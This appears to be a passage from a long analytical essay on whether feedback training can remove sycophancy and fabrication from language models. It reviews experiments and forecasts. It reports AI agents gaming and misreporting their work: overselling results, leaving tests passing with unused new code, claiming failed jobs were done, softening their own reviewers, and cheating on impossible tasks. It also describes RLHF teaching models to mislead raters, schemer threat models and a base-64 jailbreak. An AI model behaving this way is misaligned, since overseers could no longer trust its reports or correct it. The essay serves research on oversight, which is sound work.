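An RL-Zero model can score high for the pattern without yielding as much as its base, however. The prediction allows for a constant shift and a change of scale, so a model that yielded half as much on every question could still score close to 1. The chat-format results also suggest more change than the plain ones, but they are harder to interpret because a base model has had little or no training on that format and may handle it poorly. The instruction-following model changed most in both formats. Perhaps rewarding a model for following instructions also changes how much weight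 it gives to the rest of the prompt, but Huang and Cai did not test this.

They also tested OLMo 3 models that had been through all the usual training stages, including a "Think" version that learned to reason at length before answering. On 240 factual claims in the plain format, an opposing opinion raised the chance of switching by 39 points for the 7-billion-parameter base model, 50 points for the ordinary assistant built from it, and 68 points for the Think version. At 32 billion parameters the figures were 35, 29 and 33 points, so the larger Think version yielded about as much as its base. The test recorded each model's verdict without letting it reason first, so these figures cannot show whether a reasoning model does better when it can use the skill that its outcome training developed.

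### Reasoning models in commercial use

The best evidence for the inheritance reading comes from a larger model, OpenAI's o3. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic reported that every model it examined from either company, except o3, showed some sycophancy towards simulated users. OpenAI had trained o3 heavily with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering, so the inheritance reading predicts this result.

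It is one model, though, and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released the same day, was among the models that showed sycophancy. OpenAI also trained both models on much besides checked outcomes. The comparison shows that a heavily outcome-trained model can have little sycophancy, but not whether outcome training was the reason.

o3 fabricated more than its predecessor did. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release, gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 fabricated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1. o3 also answered more of them correctly than o1 did, 59% against 47%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. If one model can improve on sycophancy and get worse on fabrication,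 a forecast has to treat the two flaws separately.

The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports less sycophancy and fabrication in a later reasoning model. On a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI measured fabrication as the share of factual claims that contained an error, which was 65% smaller for the reasoning version than for o3. This result and the PersonQA results do not form a single trend, because PersonQA scores whole answers and the later test scores individual claims.

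OpenAI's method of reducing sycophancy matters more for the argument than the size of the drop. OpenAI graded the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. This supports the view that feedback can correct sycophancy when training targets it directly, but it offers little support for the view that sycophancy disappears as models learn from checked outcomes. Newer models have since replaced all of the models tested, so the figures are more useful for assessing the argument than for describing the assistants people use today.

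### Fabrication when every training problem has an answer

Outcome training can make a model more willing to invent an answer, as Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) showed in a controlled experiment in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They took 40,307 competition mathematics problems with known answers and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable by deleting a necessary condition, making one vague, adding an impossible one, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

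In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers whose average is 35 and 7/17. The original problem gave the first number in the sequence, but the altered one does not. After ordinary outcome training, a model assumed without any basis that there had been 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, the same model responded that many sequences fit the description and that it did not know the answer.

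Shi and colleagues trained four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. A model earned 1 point for answering an answerable problem correctly or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. Every prompt told the model that it could reply "I don't know", but in ordinary outcome training all the problems were answerable, so that reply never earned a point. In a second version, unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training set. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions, first after ordinary training and then after the second version.

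| Model | Word problems (UMWP) | Factual questions (SelfAware) | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Ordinary outcome training cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. The models learned to guess because training sometimes rewarded guessing but never rewarded admitting ignorance. The training data contained no examples of people bluffing, and no rater preferred confident answers.

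The remedy worked well in the three larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. The models must have learned to recognise at least some of the faulty problems, so the improvement does not seem to come from a general reluctance to answer. A model that could not tell faulty problems from solvable ones would score 0.1 points on average by refusing, and 0.9 times its chance of solving a solvable problem by answering. Refusing would then score higher only if that chance were below one in nine. Accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points on four of the five sets of solvable mathematics problems, and fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on the fifth, a set of 40 competition questions.

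The gain also carried over from mathematics to factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", which nobody can answer. A question about a stranger's birthday has an answer that the model lacks, so the model has to judge its own knowledge to decline it. Shi and colleagues used only mathematics for their solvable test questions, so their figures do not show whether the trained models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

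The training also needs unanswerable problems, which were difficult to produce. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples by hand and judged that o3-mini had produced a properly unanswerable problem about 87% of the time, and GPT-4o about 67%. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With o3-mini's problems making up 10% of the training set, roughly 1.3% of the set would have rewarded a model for declining a problem that was not properly unanswerable. Even in mathematics, the quality of the check depended on people and models who could not always tell whether a problem had a solution.

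### Paying a model to abstain

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models directly for admitting ignorance. On short questions, a correct answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a badly formatted answer −0.2. They also made a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable. The table shows results for two models on two sets of factual questions, with one version of the training for each model. Wrong answers are given as a percentage of all questions, and the rest are mostly refusals.

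| Model | Test | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 2.7% | 70.6% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| | TriviaQA | 33.7% | 65.9% | 41.2% | 18.8% |
| MiMo-7B | SimpleQA | 1.9% | 51.1% | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| | TriviaQA | 36.5% | 61.5% | 43.3% | 26.9% |

Fabrication fell substantially, and the models also gave more correct answers than before on the easier TriviaQA questions. MiMo-7B learned to refuse first. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply within about 40 training steps, and its correct answers rose noticeably only after that.

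The size of the reward for refusing also limits what the training can achieve. When a refusal earns 0.1, a model earns more on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 10%. After training, Qwen3-4B was right on about 12% of the SimpleQA questions it still answered, and MiMo-7B on about 13%. Both figures are just above that threshold, so the models fabricate about as much as the reward allows. A developer who wanted an assistant to answer only when it was probably right would need a larger reward for refusing, but other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can then teach a model to stop answering altogether.

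Wang and colleagues also dropped the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Under the formula for preference training, that removes the term that preserves inherited habits, whether good or bad. This may help explain how a few dozen steps changed the models so much. It may also have weakened Qwen3-4B's mathematics. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 62.5% to 55.0% in the version shown in the table, while MiMo-7B's rose from 49.2% to 66.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect their mathematics data was worse than the data Qwen3-4B had originally learned from.

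When a model is trained not to fabricate in longer answers, it can end up making fewer claims or declining to answer. Longer answers have no single correct string to compare them with, so Wang and colleagues had another language model split each answer into claims and check each one against reference documents. An answer counted as accurate only if every claim had support, and an answer with no claims also counted. On open questions from a test called LongFact, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 38% to about 75% during training, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2. On another test, FactScore, the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 5.2, and the model declined to answer about 30% of the questions.

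Shorter answers are an acceptable trade-off for fewer falsehoods, and the researchers tried to limit the shortening by penalizing answers with too little detail. But if a check covers only false claims, a model can pass it by leaving things out. A patient who asks about a treatment's risks may be worse off with a short, accurate answer that omits the main risk.

### How much of a stronger system outcome training will shape

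The claim that stronger systems will owe more of their behaviour to outcome training has the widest support. Silver and Sutton agree with Byrnes on this, but on almost nothing that follows from it. Measurements of current models are less clear. In most of the recipes that *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* covers, reinforcement learning after the preference stage left the pattern of yielding largely unchanged. The exception was OLMo 2 at 32 billion parameters, the largest model in its family, which acquired most of its final pattern during the outcome stage. One model cannot establish that the effect grows with size, but it shows that an outcome stage can substantially change this behaviour.

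Byrnes draws a distinction that limits how much any of these tests can settle. He thinks that nearly all behavioural tendencies in current language models come from pretraining, and that a little reinforcement learning raises some of them above others. He thinks that he and Silver and Sutton are discussing systems in which nearly all the tendencies come from reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models are not such systems because, although they skip the demonstrations and the ratings, they still start from a network pretrained on an enormous amount of text. The survival of the base model's pattern fits Byrnes's description of current models.

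The tests so far are therefore fairly good evidence about systems built the way today's are, but only indirect evidence about the systems that Silver and Sutton predict. A system never pretrained on human text would not inherit sycophancy from it. It is unclear when anyone will build such a system that can hold a conversation, and Silver and Sutton's own example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs.

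### What else might disappear with imitation

Byrnes's main objection is that imitation gives a model good habits as well as bad ones. Most people do not lie every time it would benefit them, and a model that learns to write as they do picks up some of this restraint. An agent that learns only from rewards has only the restraint those rewards reinforce. Byrnes expects such an agent to be "sociopathic", and he thinks it makes little difference whether the agent reasons explicitly about its reward or simply comes to treat ruthless behaviour as normal. He points out that an agent can cooperate without kindness, by calculating what it stands to gain or lose, so rewarding successful cooperation does not particularly favour compassion.

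In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that some failures of AI control that now seem minor will "come roaring back" as a serious problem. His reason is that developers write the reward functions of reinforcement learning agents in code, while they can instruct a language model in ordinary language. A language model usually understands what a person means by "make the tests pass", because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about software. An agent that learns only from a line of code that counts passed tests may rewrite the tests instead, since that can earn the same reward.

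He worries less about current models. When o3 turned out to be dishonest in some situations, he considered this a minor training problem that companies would soon correct. He reasoned that if feedback can teach a model that a right answer in mathematics is good, it can also teach it that flagrant lying is bad. The usual reply is that developers can fix the failures they find and still miss the ones that appear only in situations they never tested.

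Byrnes would prefer to give future agents something like human social instincts, which include a drive to be liked and admired. He suggests that this drive helps explain why some prisoners keep a secret under torture. It may also explain why people flatter each other. If so, the restraint that Byrnes wants to preserve and the sycophancy that proponents of the inheritance reading hope to remove may have a common source, and a training method that removed one could weaken the other. This is a conjecture about both people and machines, and none of the experiments described here bears on it.

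Silver and Sutton's partial answer is a reward function that is itself a neural network, which chooses and combines measurements according to what the user wants. For the request "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the reward function would adapt to "correct any misalignment". The agent would optimise the measurements from day to day, while the top-level goal would be the user's feedback.

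This puts the rater back at the top of the system. Whether it also brings back sycophancy depends on when the user gives the feedback. Someone who says a cake tasted good has already eaten it, but someone who praises investment advice five minutes after receiving it is judging before the consequences have arrived, which is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. Their list of grounded signals also includes likes, visits and sales. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had learned partly from users' clicks, and a like on an answer is much the same kind of signal.

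### Tasks with a result to check and tasks without one

The inheritance argument holds up fairly well on tasks with a checkable result, but developers have to include training problems that elicit the flaw. Training on unanswerable problems taught models to stop guessing, while training on ordinary problems taught them to guess more. The same approach might work for deference. A developer could add a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to a mathematics problem and reward the model only for the correct answer. The OLMo 3 results suggest that training on mathematics and code alone does not teach models to stop deferring.

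Outcome training is much harder to apply to advice. The ELEPHANT scores hardly changed during the outcome stage and stayed high in both models. No program can check whether a model should have told someone that he had treated his sister badly. Clients can give their opinions of advice the same afternoon, but its consequences become clear only later, if at all, and are a weak signal. Suppose that honest advice raises a client's chance of success in business from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need to follow about 1,560 clients who received honest advice and as many who received flattery, possibly for years.

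Long projects fall between the two. Silver and Sutton describe agents that work for months towards a distant goal and, as a scientist might, take steps that look useless or harmful at the time. The final result may be easy to measure even if nobody can tell which step produced it. Until then, people have to decide whether to let the project continue based on what the agent tells them. A reward that arrives only at the end does not directly penalize a misleading progress report in the third month.

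The argument holds best for fabricated answers to questions with checkable answers, as long as the grading gives credit for admitting ignorance. It fails for flattery in advice because it assumes that checks penalise the flaw, and in most such conversations there is nothing to check except the user's reaction.

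## The argument that uncorrected flaws already show raters cannot steer stronger systems

Developers have to rely on raters when no program can check an answer, as with most advice. According to this argument, raters have already failed at an easier version of this job, because today's assistants still flatter users and invent facts even though people can judge most of what the assistants write.

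The argument has five premises:

1. Developers wanted to remove sycophancy and fabrication.
2. They aimed feedback at these flaws with enough force to remove them.
3. The flaws survived.
4. They survived because raters could not recognise them or would not mark them down.
5. This cause gets stronger as models outgrow their raters.

The forecast depends on why the flaws survived and whether that cause will grow, so people who agree that the flaws survived can still disagree about the forecast.

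### Where the argument comes from

The blogger Scott Alexander made an early version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked hard, mainly through RLHF, to stop the chatbot from producing offensive or dangerous text, but users found ways around the training. Alexander concluded that the leading AI companies could not control their own systems. He would have worried less if the companies had a better method ready for much smarter systems, but the people he asked admitted that the companies did not.

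He also answered the objection that the flaws came from people. ChatGPT may have produced racist text partly because it had learned from racists, he wrote, but it also failed in ways no person would. It would explain how to hotwire a car if the request was in base 64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but not if the request was in plain English.

Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. It compares a person training a very capable model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in tests he designs. Because he is a poor judge, three types of candidate can pass: "Saints," who want to help him; "Sycophants," who do whatever pleases him at the time; and "Schemers," who behave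 well until they have the job and then follow their own plans.

Cotra's Sycophant is a more extreme case than today's flattering assistants, which may only have a habit of agreeing too readily. A Sycophant pursues approval as a goal and may falsify evidence to get it. In one of her examples, a financial adviser model earns approval when its customers make money. It may put their money into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent until the scheme collapses.

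Raters will catch some of this behaviour and mark it down. Cotra thought it very unclear whether that would teach a model to be honest or to hide its dishonesty better, and people might not be able to tell which had happened if the model were skilled enough. She reports that optimists think a model rewarded for honest answers to questions people can check is reasonably likely to answer honestly when people are confused or mistaken.

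### Whether developers tried hard enough

There is little reason to doubt OpenAI when it says it does not want its models to flatter people, but a developer can want to remove a flaw and still give another goal priority. Alexander guessed that OpenAI had asked its raters to reward answers that were clear and helpful, true, and inoffensive. When ChatGPT did not know something, being helpful conflicted with being truthful, and it made up an answer. He worried that training would keep replacing one flaw with another, since punishing unhelpful answers encourages false ones, and punishing false answers encourages offensive ones.

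If Alexander was right, fabrication survived because training rewarded sounding helpful more than being right. A developer can change that balance without finding better raters, just as it can change a test that gives no credit for "I don't know".

Outsiders can rarely tell how much feedback a developer aimed at a flaw, but the available evidence suggests it was often little. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, and many pairs in public preference datasets contain two equally agreeable answers. When OpenAI later trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, the flaw decreased considerably.

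Alexander himself starts with a better example of feedback aimed at one flaw. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to train a story-writing model never to include violent scenes. By his account, the researchers had to find and punish 6,000 wrong responses to halve the rate at which failures turned up, and skilled users could always find a way round the training.

If every further 6,000 examples halved the rate again, 60,000 examples would make failures about 1,000 times rarer, and 120,000 would make them about a million times rarer. This assumption is probably generous, since the remaining failures should become harder to find. But the calculation shows that "the flaw survived" can describe very different situations. A developer whose model flatters one user in a thousand has nearly solved the problem, but the same failure rate may be far too high for a model that controls something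 where a single failure would be a disaster.

Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem, and thought the same strategy might work for its next few products. He thought it would not work for systems in which even one failure would be disastrous, or which behave well only while people are watching.

Fabrication has clearly survived assistant training. Leading models tested in early 2026 still answered many SimpleQA questions wrongly when they could have declined. The claim that capitulation survived is weaker, because in several model families much of it appeared only during assistant training.

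### Whether raters were the cause

The failed-correction reading is right only if the flaws survived because of the raters, and Alexander's most striking example does not support this. Any rater who saw ChatGPT explain how to hotwire a car would mark the answer down. The failure presumably survived because training included too few requests in base 64, and what the model learned from plain English did not carry over to them. Developers may find it harder to cover every situation as models take on more kinds of work, but this problem does not depend on whether raters can judge the answers they see.

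"AGI in sight", a 2023 online essay from the AI company Conjecture, argued that RLHF had not worked well so far, citing models that were often unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent in ways people had predicted. The clearest challenge to this premise came from Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 and accepts the argument's conclusion. He replied in a LessWrong comment that these were poor examples. He thought models gave such answers mostly because they could not yet predict which responses people would rate highly, a limit of ability that was shrinking quickly as models improved.

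In the same comment, Christiano called RLHF "obviously inadequate" for aligning really powerful models. He expected that people would eventually fail to understand the consequences of the actions a model proposes. He also thought that RLHF could not effectively constrain a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Neither reason depends on today's false answers, so someone can reject the inference from current flaws and still accept his forecast.

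If Christiano is right, more capable models will make fewer errors that raters dislike and can see, but not necessarily fewer of the others. Suppose a weak model makes 100 errors, of which raters would catch 90. A stronger model might make a tenth as many visible errors and just as many hidden ones, leaving 9 visible and 10 hidden. It would make far fewer errors overall, but raters would miss more than half of them.

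Evidence since 2023 supports his explanation only in part. Some later models fabricate less, but OpenAI's o3 fabricated more than its predecessor. Poor prediction of ratings also does not explain all sycophancy, because public reward models scored agreement above correction on a sizeable minority of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. On those prompts, a model that predicted the scores perfectly could still score higher by agreeing with the user.

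Christiano gave RLHF more credit in a longer essay the same year, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he thought it had been valuable for fixing basic problems that are everywhere in pretrained models. This is almost the reverse of the failed-correction reading, because he regards the inherited flaws as the part of the problem that feedback can fix.

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), separates everyday flaws from the larger danger even more sharply. In her deliberately simplified scenario, a company trains a model, "Alex", with human feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks. She thinks this training, with some obvious precautions, would be enough to fix the problems that make a model hard to sell, such as prejudiced speech, encouraging addictive behaviour or deleting an entire codebase by mistake. The larger danger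 comes from raters' systematic errors, because a model that understands its raters well can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them, and training pushes it to do so.

Surviving flaws are weaker evidence than they seem that raters cannot steer stronger systems. If they show this, then flaws that disappear should be some evidence that raters can. But in Cotra's scenario the everyday flaws disappear and the company still loses control. The danger she describes depends much more on whether training rewards deceiving raters and whether raters can detect the deception.

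### Errors raters missed and errors they could not catch

When a rater approves a false answer, the model receives the same reward whether the rater was careless or could not have known the answer was false. But the difference matters for forecasting whether raters can supervise stronger systems.

Raters may miss an error because they lacked time, the relevant documents or a reason to look, or because they could not have found it however long they worked unaided. To tell which, a developer can give a sample of approved answers to skilled people with no time limit and access to the sources. If these people find errors, the raters could have found them too, at least with enough support. If they find none, either the answers are sound or they cannot detect the errors, and only other evidence, such as the eventual result, can settle which.

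Which errors raters catch depends partly on money. Rating a million comparisons at three minutes each takes 50,000 hours. If each one needed 16 hours of expert work, the total would be 16 million hours, or about 8,000 people working for a year. No developer is likely to pay for that, so errors that people could catch with enough time would get through. But checking a random 1% this carefully would take about 80 person-years, which a large company could afford. The developer could then measure how often quick ratings are wrong and perhaps correct for the pattern.

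Evidence about errors that raters did not catch mostly shows how much developers have been willing to spend on checking. The forecast about superhuman models depends on errors that raters could not catch. Experiments on those are harder to design, because researchers need a way to know the right answer that the raters don't have.

### Raters working against the clock

The best-known experiment on how RLHF affects raters gave them too little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues first trained the models, which had about 7 billion parameters, to imitate good examples.

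They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from human judgements of answers to such questions, and another learned from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

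Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The raters judged answers from the models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The final column shows how often they approved a wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
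|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was unearned. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the models trained with RLHF. Less effort does not explain this, since raters on the reading task used their full three minutes either way, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds on average, against 540).

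Before RLHF, the model already made up evidence for its answers, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant to the question. After RLHF, it still made up evidence, and raters found it more convincing. In one case it used invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the rater agreed because of them. Feedback had made the flaw harder to notice without removing it.

The programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, an incorrect program usually failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests.

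People could have caught the errors that these raters missed. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Guessing would get half of the questions wrong, and even before RLHF the raters did only a little better than that. When Wen and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

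### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues said they used a standard RLHF procedure and did not encourage the models to mislead anyone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the procedure was standard. When they ran the study's code, they found that the reading model, after training, almost always chose the same letter, A or B, whatever the question was.

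The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models scored only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without seeing the passage. The model usually could not find the right answer, and the reward models had no way to check whether it had, so it could improve its score mainly by sounding more convincing. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

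Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. They gave both the model and its reward model the whole passage, switched to a newer Llama model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy falls did not return. They could not say whether the newer model or the new prompts had prevented it.

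Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real raters with little time cannot check a long document either. That is true of much rating work, but their paper did not mention these limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's work with human raters, and they tested only one of its three settings. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that products trained on users' reactions have already shown it, but they doubt that the original study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

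The study still shows that people under time pressure can miss persuasive errors, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models persuasive at the expense of accuracy. The two sets of results suggest that training improved accuracy when the model could find the truth and the reward could check it, and mainly improved persuasion when neither was possible.

A superhuman model could often find the right answer when its raters could not check it, a combination neither study tested. Training's effect would depend on whether raters find true answers easier to believe than false ones. If a true answer wins 60% of comparisons, because real evidence fits together better than invented evidence, the reward gap is about 0.4 in favour of truth, and training would weakly favour honesty. If invented evidence is equally convincing, the gap is zero and the model keeps its existing habits.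 If a false answer can be more convincing, because its writer is free to invent exactly what the rater wants to hear, training would favour dishonesty.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

Experiments with a strong model and a weak supervisor come closer to this situation. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models in place of human raters. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Then they compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels, using the measure

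share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the accuracy of the small model, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

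The large student models consistently did better than their teachers. Burns and colleagues added a training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident predictions even when the teacher disagreed. With it, a GPT-4 model whose teacher was at about the level of GPT-2 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. The students gained much less over their teachers at predicting which chat answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

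The students could outdo their teachers because pretraining had already taught them much of what the tasks required, so the labels only had to bring out skills they had. The inheritance reading tends to leave out this benefit of pretraining. A system with less knowledge from human text might copy its supervisor's mistakes more closely.

How much a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher labels 20% of examples wrongly. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, and the student may learn the correct rule and score well above 80%. But if the teacher is wrong exactly when a user sounds confident, the rule "agree with confident users" predicts every mistake, and a capable student can learn it perfectly. Raters who favour agreement make predictable mistakes of this kind, so the improvement possible with random mistakes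 may not carry over to sycophancy.

Burns and colleagues gave two other reasons for caution. Human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors, because the future model will have been trained on so much human writing. Their experiments also used tasks that people can do, so the large model's pretraining text may already have contained the answers or something close to them, which will not be true of problems that nobody has solved.

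### Long tasks that are hard to check

Long projects carried out by current agents offer another test, because raters may fall behind there before models are superhuman in general. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), one researcher who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on such projects reports that the models often oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, or hard to check with a program.

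In one project, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described the unused code as an "additive approach". In another project, an agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script produced errors, but the agent reported that the job was done.

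The models usually gave a correct account when asked directly. For example, when the researcher asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. A rater who always asked that question could have marked down many of these reports, so this part of the problem looks like errors that people could have caught but did not. Automatic follow-up questions during training might be an easy remedy, although a model could also learn to answer them falsely.

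Using another model as a reviewer, a common proposal for helping raters, worked less well than one might hope. The reviewers described simple cases reasonably well, but persuasive write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it had not. They often missed cheating unless the researcher told them what kind to look for. An agent that launched its own reviewer sometimes gave it instructions that made the review less critical. Runs in which agents cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest runs that achieved more.

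The account rests mainly on one person's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. The researcher set them very difficult tasks and let them run for long periods, which probably made failures more common, and could not always tell dishonesty from lack of ability. The account also includes only failures that the researcher eventually noticed, so it leaves out any errors that nobody could catch. It is good evidence that quick checks miss a lot, but it cannot show how much careful checks would miss.

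One figure does not depend on the researcher's impressions. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on about 20% of tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, even when clearly instructed not to, which was similar to the rate for earlier models. If the researcher is right that Anthropic was trying to reduce cheating, the flaw survived a deliberate effort to remove it. But any apparent success on an impossible task must involve cheating, so the people measuring it could easily recognise it. The result supports the claim that correction can fail, but not that it fails because people cannot judge the work.

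The researcher blames poor incentives in reinforcement learning, particularly the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. On that account, the models got better at overselling because training rewarded the appearance of success, so the flaw was not inherited from pretraining. This matches what Wen and colleagues observed, but with commercial models and without truncated passages. However, the researcher is outside Anthropic and could not inspect the training.

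The researcher's forecasts depend on how easy the work is to check. The researcher gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as the researcher's own tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs cannot help, and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

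Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that almost all the arguments for serious difficulty with RLHF apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He also thought debate and similar methods, which build on RLHF, might plausibly work for mildly superhuman systems. The Redwood account suggests that trouble can start earlier on long projects, where a model can produce more work than its supervisor can check even if it is no more capable than she is. More time and better tools can still help her, but nobody has yet shown how much they would help with work she could not judge even with unlimited time.

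## How far the origin of a flaw should move a forecast

Whether a surviving flaw counts against raters depends on how likely it was to survive if raters could steer stronger models. Bayes' rule makes that judgement explicit. Let C be the claim that raters cannot steer superhuman models by feedback, and let E be a finding about today's models. Then

P(C | E) = P(C) · P(E | C) / [P(C) · P(E | C) + P(not C) · P(E | not C)]

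A finding that is equally likely whether or not C is true should not change the forecast. The probabilities in this section are illustrative and do not come from any study. Readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that raters cannot steer superhuman models, and a flaw then survives feedback that barely targeted it. She thinks the flaw had a 90% chance of surviving if raters cannot steer such models and a 60% chance if they can, because a flaw that training barely targets usually stays. Her estimate rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The table adds two other findings and two other starting points.

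| Finding | Chance of it if raters cannot steer | Chance of it if they can | Chance that they cannot, from 50% | From 20% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw survives feedback barely aimed at it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 27% | 86% |
| A flaw survives strong, targeted feedback | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 53% | 95% |
| A targeted fix works on a checkable task | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% | 16% | 75% |

Most public evidence on flattery concerns feedback that barely targeted it, including the feedback used in the GPT-4o update and the preference datasets in which many comparisons tie on agreeableness.

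Published cases of a flaw surviving strong, targeted feedback are rare. The closest example is the cheating on impossible tasks that Redwood Research describes. Outsiders don't know how hard Anthropic tried to stop it, and something other than the raters' judgement may have failed, so this case doesn't justify moving the forecast all the way to 82%.

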